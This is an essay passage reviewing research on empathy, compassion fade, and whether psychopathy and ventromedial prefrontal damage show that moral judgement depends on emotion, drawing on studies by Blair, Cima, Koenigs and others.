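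If somebody is equally distressed by reports of one dying child and of eight, her distress doesn't help her tell which disaster is worse, because its likelihood ratio is 1. Her distress may still be excellent evidence that something terrible has happened, but she has to look at the figures to find out how many children are dying.

Some psychologists make the stronger claim that compassion falls as the number of victims grows, which they call compassion fade. In 2014 Västfjäll, Slovic and others reported that feelings and donations were greatest for a single child and began to decline with the second. A replication with eight children found no such decline, so the evidence for a fall is mixed. There is much stronger evidence that compassion fails to rise in proportion to the number of victims. Either pattern would make the strength of a donor's feelings a bad way to compare two charities.

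Bloom's imaginary vaccine programme is a harder case than a choice between charities. A girl dies from a reaction to the vaccine, and the public demands that the government stop vaccinating, although the programme saves many more children than it harms. The girl has grieving parents, while the children the vaccine saved are healthy and don't know that it saved them. The failed replications don't settle how people would react, because those experiments were about children who were already ill or hungry. But empathy might not be the only reason for a government to end the programme. Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, and they could hold that view without feeling anything for the girl.

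### Holding back compassion

Bloom writes as if empathy were narrow by nature. The psychologists Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne proposed in 2011 that people instead suppress the feeling because they expect that caring about many victims will demand a lot of them or overwhelm them. They showed participants either one child from Darfur or eight. Only the participants who expected to have to decide whether to donate felt less compassion for eight children than for one.

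In further experiments, Cameron and Payne found the drop among people who were good at controlling their emotions but not among those who were bad at it. They also produced it by telling people to control their feelings. If numbers were just too abstract to arouse feeling, neither people's ability to control their emotions nor being told to do so should make this difference. But other studies of one and eight victims have replicated badly, so these results also need repeating with large samples.

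Newer experiments by Tagesson and colleagues give the idea modest support. They ran five studies with 4,776 people, partly to test an earlier finding by Hasson and others that people feel more empathy for outsiders after reading that empathy is unlimited. Reading this generally made no difference, but reading that empathy is limited often reduced it. In the first study, the "limited" message lowered people's empathy for a man of another race by about 0.28 standard deviations compared with a control group. In the second, where the man was of their own race, it lowered donations by a similar amount. The statistical evidence for each of these drops was weak, and the effect didn't appear on every measure.

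If people hold back compassion to protect themselves, its absence is poor evidence about the victims. Suppose a man passes a beggar every day on his way to work and no longer feels anything. His numbness may have come from learning that the beggar is fine, or from wanting to keep his money and get to work on time. He can check by asking whether he would feel more if helping took no money or time. If so, his numbness reflects what he would have to give up more than what the beggar needs.

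Bloom attributes the bias to empathy, which makes relying on empathy less the obvious remedy. Cameron and Payne attribute part of it to the wish to avoid a burden, and that wish would remain even if people stopped empathising. People can also use reasoning to get out of helping, for instance by telling themselves that aid is always wasted without checking whether it is.

### Whether to cultivate empathy or replace it

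Masterson accepts that empathy has the faults Bloom describes, but he thinks people should cultivate it instead of suppressing it. He argues that conscience cannot develop without empathy, and that people continue to need it to refine their moral concepts. On this view, an adult who may be able to work out that a policy is cruel without sharing anyone's pain still understands what cruelty is partly because she has felt for people who suffered from it. If she had suppressed her empathy from childhood, she might have little compassion left to guide with reason.

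Masterson also questions whether Bloom can separate thought from feeling so neatly. Adam Smith, whom Bloom cites as the source of his definition, thought the two were entangled. What a mother feels when her sick baby cries depends on her knowledge of illness, which the baby lacks. People can even sympathise with the dead, who feel nothing. In these cases sympathy includes an understanding of the situation, so more knowledge could improve the sympathy.

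Bloom's alternative, which he calls rational compassion, is to care about others without sharing their pain and to use reason to decide whom to help. He thinks a parent whose son is panicking over his homework should stay calm and make a plan with him, and that doctors who share their patients' suffering burn out. This is sensible advice about distress, but it does less to solve the problems of partiality and numbers. People can have more compassion for their own children than for a stranger's, and participants who read about eight sick children reported no more "sympathy and compassion" than those who read about one. Rational compassion relies mostly on reason to correct these biases, so Masterson asks why reason couldn't correct empathy as well. Persson and Savulescu defend much the same position, though they concede that empathy can't accommodate large numbers of people and that reflection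 can only partly make up for its faults.

One way to approach this question is to study unusually impartial people. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) compared two such groups with a control group from the general population. One group consisted of effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence to find where donations do the most good. The other consisted of people who had given an organ, usually a kidney, to a stranger.

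| Group | Number of people | Average share of income given to charity | Concern for others | Tests of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists | 119 | 15.6% | Similar to controls | Better than controls |
| Organ donors | 65 | 10.5% | Higher than controls | Better on one test, worse on another |
| Controls | 176 | 3.7% | – | – |

The organ donors did well on tests of impartiality, though they should have done badly if empathy made people partial. Both groups of altruists were more willing than the controls to approve of helping distant strangers when this did more good than helping someone close. Both also chose the more effective charity more often when dividing money between charities, even though the organ donors, when asked directly, rated effectiveness as less important than the controls did.

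Law and colleagues then tested whether empathy and reasoning each predicted impartial or effective giving after controlling for the other. On several measures, both did. In all three groups, more empathic people had more impartial attitudes. Among the altruists, those who scored higher on empathy or reasoning gave more to effective charities. Empathy had no significant negative association with any measure of altruism in these analyses. Reasoning sometimes did, since effective altruists who scored higher on it reported giving away a smaller share of their income.

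The study is correlational, so it can't show that empathy made anyone impartial. Giving to strangers may make people more empathic, or a third trait may cause both. Law and colleagues say that experiments are needed to find out, such as arousing empathy in people who must choose between someone close and someone distant with a greater need. The samples were also smaller than planned. With 65 organ donors, the study had a good chance of detecting only fairly strong associations.

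Another problem with using the study against Bloom is that its empathy score did not measure whether people shared other people's pain. The score combined concern for others, awareness of one's own emotions, and low scores on two psychopathy scales. Bloom could reply that concern for others is exactly what he recommends, and that the organ donors are examples of compassion. The results are evidence against the idea that warm feeling and impartial helping conflict, but they have little bearing on his narrower complaint about shared feeling.

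One result from the control group even gives him some support. Among people with low reasoning scores, the more empathic ones cared less about whether a donation was effective, while among people with high scores, the more empathic ones cared more. This was an exploratory analysis of what people said they valued, so it needs confirming. But it is what we would expect if empathy makes people want to help and they then have to work out for themselves who needs help most.

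## Psychopathy: which feelings and judgements differ

If feelings help people recognise harm and wrongdoing, people with unusually weak feelings for others should judge some acts differently from everyone else. Psychologists have looked for such differences in psychopathy, a cluster of traits that includes callousness, shallow emotion, lack of guilt and antisocial conduct. There is fairly good evidence that psychopathic people have less empathy on average, though the difference is smaller than in the popular image of a psychopath who feels nothing for anyone and can't tell right from wrong. The evidence that psychopathic people judge right and wrong differently is weaker and depends a good deal on how researchers ask.

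### Who counts as psychopathic

In prisons and secure hospitals, researchers usually measure psychopathy with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. A trained assessor interviews the person, reads the institution's files on them and scores 20 items at 0, 1 or 2, so totals run from 0 to 40. Most items belong to one of four groups, called facets, which researchers often combine into two broader factors.

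| Facet | Typical items | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Superficial charm, lying, manipulation | 1 |
| Affective | Shallow emotion, lack of guilt, callousness | 1 |
| Lifestyle | Impulsiveness, irresponsibility, living off others | 2 |
| Antisocial | Poor self-control, early behaviour problems, many kinds of crime | 2 |

The usual cut-off for high psychopathy is 30 points. In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026) applied it to 804 American prisoners, 178 of whom reached it. They cite estimates that about 1.2% of adults have high psychopathy, compared with up to 25% of prisoners. Factor 1 covers the traits that most people associate with psychopaths, such as charm and callousness, and is worth up to 16 points. Some of the 178 men scored only 8 on it and reached the cut-off by scoring highly on nearly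 everything else.

Antisocial personality disorder is a psychiatric diagnosis based on persistent antisocial behaviour. Blair (2007) points out in *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy* that it doesn't depend on any particular emotional problem. A man who gets into fights whenever he loses his temper, and feels terrible about them afterwards, could have the disorder without being psychopathic. Several psychiatric conditions make people more prone to this explosive aggression. Psychopathic people are also unusually likely to use aggression to get something they want, as a mugger does.

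Many studies of psychopathy use students or other volunteers rather than criminals. The volunteers fill in a questionnaire, saying for instance how far they agree that they are "not concerned about the losers" in life. Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types*, report that total scores on such questionnaires correlate with checklist totals at only 0.29 to 0.44. For the Factor 1 traits, some studies suggest that the two kinds of measure share less than 3% of their variation. Correlations between different questionnaires also vary widely, from 0.19 to 0.79. So a student who scores higher than most of her class on a questionnaire may have little in common with a prisoner who scores 32 on the checklist.

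Kennealy, Skeem and Lilienfeld (2021) compared the checklist with one of the main questionnaires in 1,281 offenders, and the two seemed to fit different conceptions of psychopathy, so the difference isn't only between students and prisoners. Psychologists also disagree about whether psychopathy is a single syndrome (Lilienfeld, 2014). The questionnaire's three main dimensions are only weakly correlated. On several measures, people with more of the emotional and interpersonal traits tend to be less prone to depression, while those with more of the impulsive and antisocial traits tend to be more prone to it. A total score can hide these opposite tendencies because they cancel out.

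### Learning from other people's distress

The psychologist James Blair has the best-known theory of how psychopathy affects morality. Some animals stop attacking when their opponent submits. In the 1990s Blair suggested that humans have a similar mechanism, which makes them hold back when somebody looks distressed, and that psychopaths may lack it.

His later version is about learning. Suppose a small boy snatches a toy and the other child cries. Most children find such crying unpleasant. The boy's amygdala, a brain structure that helps people learn what is good and bad for them, links snatching with this unpleasantness. The next time he thinks of snatching a toy, the amygdala signals that something unpleasant will follow. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex represents how bad that outcome would be, which helps steer him away from snatching.

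In the model-free learning rule, the victim's distress is the punishment. If another child's crying counts as −10 and the learning rate is 0.3, the value of snatching falls to −6.57 after three episodes, as the value of asking questions did for the employee whose manager ridiculed her. If the crying counts as only −1 for a callous boy, the value falls to about −0.66, and the pleasure of having the toy could easily outweigh that. He may still know perfectly well that snatching makes other children cry.

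Blair cites evidence that psychopathic people's bodies react less to others' distress and that they are worse at recognising sad and fearful faces. He also reports that their parents' efforts to teach them how to behave had less influence. He doubts that childhood abuse is the basic cause, because abuse tends to make people react more strongly to threats, and a study of about 3,500 pairs of twins found that callous traits were highly heritable.

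Prinz suggested instead that parents could teach right from wrong by punishment, without empathy. Blair objects that adults punish children for breaking dress codes as well as for hitting, yet children treat the two kinds of rule differently. Evidence from psychopathy can't easily settle this dispute, because psychopathic people also learn poorly from unpleasant things that happen to themselves. A psychopathic boy would learn less from his parents' anger as well as from his victim's tears.

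### How much empathy is missing

Campos, Pasion and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. Samples with higher psychopathy scored lower on emotional empathy by 0.40 standard deviations and on cognitive empathy by 0.22. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the more psychopathic samples has less emotional empathy than about 66% of the comparison group, but more than the remaining third. The same person has less cognitive empathy than about 59% of the comparison group, so the con man who reads his victims unusually well is not typical.

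The pattern was reversed in groups selected for antisocial behaviour, which scored 0.43 standard deviations lower on cognitive empathy but only 0.11 lower on emotional empathy. Within psychopathy, emotional empathy correlated most strongly with callous traits (−0.34 to −0.46) and more weakly with traits closer to antisocial behaviour (−0.03 to −0.21). These results are a good reason not to assume that a violent criminal lacks empathy.

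It is less clear whether psychopathic people share others' feelings less or just care less. Researchers often measure what they call affective empathy with a questionnaire about sympathy and concern for unfortunate people. Radecki and colleagues object that this measures concern, which is closer to compassion. Among the prisoners they studied, the high-psychopathy group reported less concern and less tendency to see things from other people's point of view. Only the difference in concern remained after each was adjusted for the other.

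These scores depend on what people say about themselves. A manipulative prisoner might claim to be more caring than he is, and a man who has never felt much for others may not realise that anything is missing. *Psychopathy, pain, and pain empathy* cites research on imprisoned men that linked psychopathy to weaker bodily responses to other people's pain, but not to lower self-reported empathy. Questionnaires could therefore underestimate the difference. But the men may have felt as much as they said, even though their bodies reacted less, since the Iowa experiments showed how hard it is to infer a feeling from sweat.

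### Fear and threat

In a 2016 review, Sylco Hoppenbrouwers and colleagues found that psychopathic people have trouble detecting threats and responding to them, but found much less convincing evidence that they consciously feel less fear. Psychologists have long described psychopaths as fearless, but the review pointed out that researchers had used the word "fear" for quite different things, and it examined the evidence for each separately.

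A man might step into the road without noticing a van. His heart may speed up less than other people's would, yet once he sees how close the van is, he may feel as frightened as anyone. Even if the feeling itself were normal, his fear would be a poor warning because it would often come too late. A man who noticed the van immediately but felt no fear would have a different problem, though an observer might call both men fearless.

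The 2025 meta-analysis by Eisenbarth and colleagues seems to cast doubt on the idea that psychopathy involves an emotional deficit. Across all tasks, the correlation between psychopathy and emotional responsiveness was −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.09. For Factor 1, which includes shallow emotion, the correlation was 0.02.

However, the analysis tested whether the checklist and the questionnaires give different results, so it included only studies that had used both. Only eight of the 80 otherwise suitable studies could provide the data. The analysis left out brain imaging and bodily responses because too few of the studies had measured them. This excluded most of the kinds of evidence behind the claims about weak responses to threats and to others' distress.

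The remaining tasks varied widely. Participants had to identify emotions, control their reactions to upsetting pictures, rate signals that came before something unpleasant, or choose cards in the Iowa Gambling Task. Reckless gambling isn't clear evidence of a lack of emotion, because it may come from indifference to losing or from strong excitement about winning. Leaving out the tests of gambling and impulse control made no real difference to the result, but left even less data.

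The eight studies give reason to doubt that psychopathic people do badly at everything that involves emotion, but they provide little evidence about whether these people feel less when they see someone hurt. Eisenbarth and colleagues say they can't draw a firm conclusion about psychopathy and emotion from their results, and that the relationship may be less robust than most theories assume.

### The search for a difference in the brain

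Blair's theory predicts abnormal activity in the amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 brain-imaging studies that looked for a link between psychopathy and the inner surface of the frontal lobes, which includes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Of 1,573 statistical tests, 85.4% found no significant relationship. The significant results were scattered widely across the area.

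If there were no relationship, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance, and nearly 15% were. Publication bias could explain some of the excess, and a single study can contribute many tests of the same data. But small studies often miss real differences, and Deming and colleagues found null results slightly less often in studies with more statistical power. There could be a modest or variable difference in this region, but the evidence doesn't support the idea that psychopaths consistently have a faulty one. The same researchers cite other reviews that found less consistent results for the amygdala than theorists had supposed.

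Radecki and colleagues measured the thickness and surface area of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, in 804 men, a far larger sample than in most earlier studies. Thickness was about the same in the high- and low-psychopathy groups, but surface area was larger in the high group in 65 of the 360 regions examined. This was surprising because earlier studies had mostly found less brain tissue in psychopaths. The researchers could use the pattern of surface area to predict about 8% of the variation in Factor 1 scores among men whose data they had not used to build the predictive model.

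Neither measure was related to how much empathy the men reported. So even if other researchers confirm this difference in the cortex, it doesn't yet explain why psychopathic men feel less concern. The scans also showed only the brain's structure, and two brains with the same structure may respond differently to a crying child.

### Hitting and talking in class

Blair's theory also predicts that people who respond weakly to suffering will find it harder to distinguish moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, from conventional rules, such as the rule against talking in class. Children can tell the two apart by the age of about three. They say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong. On Blair's account, they see the difference because hitting makes someone suffer even if the teacher allows it.

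In 1995 Blair reported that psychopaths distinguished less between moral and conventional transgressions than other people did. The philosopher Neil Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that Blair's small sample tended to say that no transgression would be acceptable, whoever allowed it. They mistakenly treated talking in class like hitting, which is surprising because one might have expected people without a moral sense to treat hitting like talking in class.

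They may have answered this way for reasons unrelated to moral understanding. A man in custody may want to look reformed, and the safest way to do that is to condemn everything. If he says that wearing pyjamas to a restaurant would be wrong even if the owner allowed it, he may be unable to distinguish breaking a dress code from committing violence, or he may just be worried about what the interviewer will think.

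In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues dealt with this problem by giving 109 imprisoned offenders a forced-choice version of the test, which left less room for trying to make a good impression. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders distinguished moral from conventional wrongs, but some individual facets of psychopathy did, as did IQ. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

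Results for young offenders are also mixed. Some earlier studies found that those with psychopathic tendencies distinguished less between the two kinds of rule because they treated too much as permissible, the opposite of the adults' mistake. SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, describes research in which juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits could tell the two kinds apart.

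Passing this test doesn't prove that someone shares the moral view he can identify. An atheist who knows a religion well can sort sins from breaches of church etiquette. Similarly, a psychopathic offender might know which acts other people regard as morally wrong without believing that those acts are wrong.

### Sacrificial dilemmas

People disagree about the right answers to sacrificial dilemmas, so a prisoner can't easily work out what an interviewer wants to hear. If an aversion to harming people stops most of us from approving of pushing the man in the footbridge case, psychopathic people should approve of it more often.

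Maaike Cima and colleagues (2010) gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions in the Netherlands. Some dilemmas involved direct physical harm, like the push, and others involved more remote harm, like pulling the switch. All three groups were more willing to cause remote harm, and they did not differ significantly on either kind of dilemma. But the psychopathic offenders seemed to have unusually flat emotions. A stressful test significantly raised levels of the stress hormone cortisol in the other two groups, but not in theirs. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

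This is a strong conclusion to draw from 14 people. The psychopathic offenders were more willing than the other groups to cause harm in eight of the 11 dilemmas where direct harm to one person would benefit others, and a larger study might have found a real difference. The researchers also asked participants whether they would do the act, not whether it would be wrong, so someone could say no to pushing the man because he would go to prison for it.

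*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants in total. The studies included sacrificial dilemmas and tests based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. In a Kohlberg test, people consider, for example, whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Their score depends on their reasons, such as avoiding punishment or protecting human rights, not on whether they approve of the theft.

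| Measure | Correlation with psychopathy | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 0.16 | Yes |
| Kohlberg tests of moral reasoning | 0.10 | No |
| Published studies, both kinds of test | 0.18 | Yes |
| Unpublished studies, both kinds of test | 0.03 | No |

A correlation of 0.16 means that psychopathy accounts for less than 3% of the variation in people's answers to the dilemmas. The difference between published and unpublished studies, though just short of statistically significant, suggests that even this may be an overestimate. Correlations in individual samples ranged from −0.41 to 0.67.

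Most of the dilemma studies used students or other volunteers. Only two of the samples, totalling 80 people, had checklist scores, and their combined correlation of 0.19 was not significant. One was Cima's. In the other, Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that psychopathic prisoners were more willing to approve of remote harm, but only those with low anxiety were also more willing to approve of direct harm. The meta-analysis therefore can't rule out a larger difference in people with severe psychopathy.

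A positive correlation also isn't necessarily a sign of bad judgement. Marshall and colleagues counted approval of sacrificing one person to save several as the abnormal answer to the dilemmas. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one with the best overall results, would say the psychopathic participants got the right answer slightly more often.

A person who approves of pushing one man to his death to save five others may not be doing so for utilitarian reasons. She may approve because she wants to save the five or because she doesn't much mind killing him. In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2015), Guy Kahane and colleagues found that people who approved of direct harm in such cases tended to score higher on a measure of psychopathic traits (a correlation of 0.29). They also tended to report slightly less concern for others,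 though this result was not quite significant.

The facets may also be related to moral judgement in opposite ways. In one of three experimental conditions in *Rational, emotional, or both?*, people with higher scores on the checklist's affective facet were less likely to judge sacrificing someone acceptable. One would expect the opposite if shallow emotion removes the objection to harming people.

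Marshall and colleagues separately analysed data from 4,294 people on which considerations they say matter to their moral judgements. More psychopathic people gave less weight to harm, with a correlation of −0.26. They also gave somewhat less weight to fairness, purity and authority.

In 2020, Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths reviewed research on people assessed with the Psychopathy Checklist. They found little support for the belief that psychopaths lack a moral sense.

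### Separating consequences from norms

Luke and colleagues reply, in *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, that the sceptical review covered only traditional dilemmas, which mix several influences on a person's answer. They used a method that estimates three quantities from a person's answers. C, sensitivity to consequences, is the probability that the consequences determine the answer. N is the probability that a moral norm, such as the norm against killing, determines the answer when the consequences don't. I is the probability that the person prefers doing nothing when neither the consequences nor a norm determines the answer.

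In the footbridge case, the consequences favour pushing and the norm forbids it. Someone will approve of the push if she goes by the consequences, or if she goes by neither and prefers to act:

probability of approving = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Researchers also use versions in which the harmful act would do more damage than good. In these versions, both the consequences and the norm count against acting, so the first C drops out of the formula. Other versions have a norm that requires action, which helps distinguish following norms from preferring to do nothing. The table shows three invented people, each with an I value of 0.5.

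| Person | C | N | Approves when the act saves more lives | Approves when the act does more damage than good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.40 | 0.50 | 55% | 15% |
| More sensitive to consequences | 0.56 | 0.50 | 67% | 11% |
| Less sensitive to norms | 0.40 | 0.10 | 67% | 27% |

A researcher using only the traditional dilemmas could not tell the last two people apart. One cares more than usual about saving lives, while the other cares less about the rule against killing and is more than twice as likely to approve of pointless harm.

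In a preregistered study of 443 people, Luke and colleagues found that those with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to norms, a difference specifically related to the interpersonal and affective facets. They found no reliable link between psychopathic traits and sensitivity to consequences or a preference for inaction. The lower sensitivity to norms is better evidence of a difference in moral judgement than a higher rate of approval in the footbridge case. But the study measured psychopathic traits, and people with elevated traits may be far below the checklist's cut-off.

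It also leaves open whether such people fail to understand society's norms or understand them and disagree. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable, and asked others whether society would. If psychopathic people misunderstood what society thinks, psychopathy should be linked as strongly to answers about society as to personal answers. If they understood it but had different standards, the link should appear mainly in the personal answers. The results suggested that both misunderstanding and disagreement contributed.

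### Accidents and frightening people

Some differences in judgement may show up only when the victim's experience matters more than it does in a trolley case. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) gave psychopathic and non-psychopathic prisoners stories in which someone caused harm on purpose, tried to cause it and failed, or caused it by accident, for example by serving a friend a dish without knowing that it would poison him. The psychopathic prisoners judged the accidents more permissible than the other prisoners did, but the two groups judged the remaining cases much the same. Young and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people don't fully appreciate what the victim goes through.

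If this is right, most people condemn accidents partly because they feel for the victim. It isn't obvious that this improves their judgement. The friend's suffering is a good reason to call an ambulance, but it doesn't show that the cook did anything wrong. The psychopathic prisoners may have judged blame more accurately, even if they noticed less of the harm.

*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* separates physical injury from emotional distress, which most dilemmas combine. People from the general population with more psychopathic traits thought it more acceptable to frighten someone, but their judgements about physical harm hardly differed from other people's. This fits Blair's theory better than most results from sacrificial dilemmas do. Almost everyone learns an explicit rule against injuring people and can apply it without feeling anything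 for the victim. There are fewer rules about when it is wrong to frighten someone, so people may have to rely more on their sense of how that fear would feel.

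## What psychopathy and brain damage show about the need for feeling

The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern idea of the psychopath, compared psychopaths to colour-blind people. A colour-blind man can learn that ripe tomatoes are red and usually get the word right without seeing what others see. Cleckley thought that psychopaths talk about right and wrong in much the same way, because they lack the emotions that give such words their meaning. Sentimentalists have often used this idea in an argument that goes roughly as follows:

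1. Psychopaths lack certain moral emotions, such as guilt and distress at other people's suffering.
2. Psychopaths lack moral understanding.
3. The lack of emotion is the best explanation for the lack of understanding.
4. So moral understanding depends on emotion.

Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, describes Prinz's thought experiment about Mary, who grew up alone without any moral feelings and then read all the great moral philosophers. She learns that killing someone for no reason violates a duty. Prinz thinks she doesn't really believe that it is wrong until the idea disturbs her. A rationalist would say that she believed it as soon as she understood the arguments. The thought experiment can't settle this disagreement, because each side will describe Mary in its own way, so it would help to find real people who resemble her.

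### Whether psychopaths lack emotion and understanding

The meta-analysis by Campos and colleagues found that psychopathic people have less emotional empathy on average, not that they have none. Larsen thinks theorists have wrongly assumed that psychopaths have no emotions, and so expected them to be unable to make moral judgements at all. If the loss is partial, their judgements should differ only partly from other people's.

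The small differences researchers have found fit Larsen's proposal, but they would also fit the view that moral judgement hardly depends on emotion. To decide between the two, researchers would need to know whether the people with the least emotion also make the most unusual judgements. Total checklist scores are a poor way to find out, since they also count impulsiveness and crime.

The claim that psychopaths lack moral understanding has less support. In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris lists many philosophers and psychologists who have accepted it, often because of Blair's small study of moral and conventional rules. He argues that people have no separate faculty for moral judgement. If they use the same general abilities to decide whether a theft was wrong as they use for other questions, a disorder couldn't remove their moral judgement and leave their other judgement intact.

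This argument may prove too little. A colour-blind man has normal powers of judgement but makes mistakes about tomatoes because he lacks information that other people have. A sentimentalist could say that psychopaths also have normal powers of judgement but lack the information that feelings provide.

It is also unclear what would count as understanding. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* distinguishes between knowing that an act is prohibited and appreciating that it is morally wrong, and raises the reasonable concern that psychopaths may use moral language only to manipulate people. But if appreciating that an act is wrong just means feeling bad about it, then anyone who lacks the feeling lacks the understanding by definition, and we learn nothing new from the argument. The argument needs a test of understanding that isn't another test of emotion. The best candidate so far is the test of whether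 people can distinguish moral from conventional wrongs, and total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the offenders in Aharoni's study did on it.

The philosopher Victor Kumar took an intermediate position in a 2016 article, arguing that psychopaths make only "proto moral judgments". On this view, their capacity for moral judgement is impaired but not absent. A psychopath might know that assault is more serious than breaking a dress code without quite seeing why assault would still be wrong if the authorities allowed it. The question of whether he makes moral judgements would then have no clear yes-or-no answer. Kumar's view makes sense of the mixed results, but it weakens the argument for sentimentalism, because if people with little guilt or empathy can partly grasp moral concepts, those emotions are at most necessary for grasping them fully.

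### Other explanations

Even if psychopaths have a moral deficit, a lack of emotion may not be the best explanation for it. In *Moral unreason*, Maibom (2005) argues that their practical reason is impaired, the ability to work out what to do and then do it. Suppose a man wants above all to stay out of prison, but robs a shop in front of a camera for less money than he could have borrowed from his sister. He has failed by his own standards. Immanuel Kant thought that morality requires people to act on principles they could consistently want everyone to follow, so a Kantian would expect someone this bad at keeping his own aims consistent to have trouble with morality too. Maibom concludes that rationalists can explain psychopaths' moral failings as well as sentimentalists can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Joshua May thinks that defects of reason explain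 them better.

However, many impulsive people wreck their own plans and still feel terrible when they hurt somebody, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation. The two explanations may also be compatible. Damasio thought his patient EVR planned badly because he had lost the emotions that normally guide planning. If Damasio was right, a lack of emotion could cause the defects of reason that Maibom describes.

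In *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, the philosopher Jeanette Kennett compares psychopaths with autistic people, two groups that psychologists have often said lack empathy. Yet many autistic people care about others and have a strong sense of duty, so Kennett doubts that a lack of empathy can explain why psychopaths don't. She thinks autistic people's moral concern fits Kant's account of morality better than Hume's.

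This comparison doesn't separate recognizing what others feel, which is cognitive empathy, from being moved by it. Autistic people usually have difficulty with cognitive empathy. An autistic woman might not notice that her remark has hurt a colleague but be upset when he tells her, whereas a psychopathic man might notice at once and not mind. Kennett's comparison is good evidence that people can have moral concern without being good at recognizing what others feel. It is much weaker evidence that they can have it without emotion, since someone moved by duty may feel awful about breaking a promise.

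Others think psychopaths have no deficit in moral understanding. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, suggest that emotions may follow from moral judgements instead of producing them. In their small study, psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did, including those in which harming someone would benefit only the person doing it. But the researchers counted anyone who scored 26 or more on the psychopathy checklist as psychopathic, below the usual cut-off of 30, so the emotional deficits in this group may have been fairly mild.

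Some philosophers reply that a real moral judgement always motivates a person at least slightly, so a man who doesn't care at all about doing wrong hasn't sincerely judged that it is wrong. Michael Smith, for instance, says that psychopaths don't really make moral judgements, at least not as other people do. Smith could agree with Cima's group about everything a psychopath says, feels and does, and still disagree with them about whether to call it a moral judgement.

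### Learning, judging and acting

The conclusion that moral understanding "depends on emotion" could mean several things. The woman with the cruel message may have needed feelings as a child to learn that humiliating people hurts them and is wrong. She may need a feeling now to judge that sending this message would be wrong. Or she may be able to judge that without one, and need a feeling only to stop herself from sending it.

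Somebody might need emotion to learn about right and wrong but keep the knowledge after the emotion has gone, just as a man who goes blind at forty still knows that tomatoes are red, although he learned it by looking at them.

Psychopathic traits usually begin in childhood, so when a psychopathic man sees nothing wrong with frightening people, it is hard to tell whether he never learned that it is wrong or lacks a feeling he would need to recognise that now. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) reports that people with more psychopathic traits differed from others in what they would choose to do, but not in what they judged acceptable. This is some evidence that people's moral judgements can differ from how they act, but the choices were hypothetical, and people may not know what they would really do.

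### Damage in adulthood

People who injure the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as adults are more informative, because they grew up with normal emotions and then lost some of them. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested six such patients. Their general intelligence and knowledge of social rules were largely intact, but all six had weak bodily responses to upsetting pictures. A neuropsychologist using interviews and reports from their families rated five of them as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

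Koenigs and colleagues compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage to other parts of the brain. Everyone answered questions about 50 situations. The patients gave normal answers when the situation had nothing to do with morality, and when it involved remote harm, like pulling the switch. The remaining 21 situations involved direct harm, like pushing the man off the footbridge, and there the results depended on whether the harm would do anyone else much good:

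| Direct harm | Example | Frontal patients compared with healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cases that almost everyone rejects | Abandoning one's baby to avoid the work of looking after it | No difference: they always said no |
| 13 cases that divide people | Smothering one's baby to save a group of people | More likely to say yes, with an odds ratio of 4.7 |

An odds ratio of 4.7 means that if a healthy person had a 50% chance of approving of some sacrifice, a patient would have about an 82% chance. The study had only six patients, and their difference from healthy people was only just significant. But *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists ten studies, including this one, in which people with frontal injuries or a related dementia were more willing to approve of such sacrifices.

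The cases the patients rejected are at least as important. Ten healthy people rated the cases that everyone rejects about as emotional as the ones that divide people. If people needed a strong feeling to see that an act is wrong, the patients should have misjudged both kinds. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules, such as those against harming people and in favour of saving as many as possible. These rules clearly forbid abandoning a baby for convenience. When the rules conflict, most people's aversion to the act helps them decide, and the patients have less of that aversion.

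So people who have already learned moral rules can probably apply them in clear cases with very little guilt or empathy, and emotion seems to matter more when rules conflict. However, the researchers asked "Would you do this?", not "Is this wrong?" A patient might have thought smothering the baby was wrong but said he would do it anyway.

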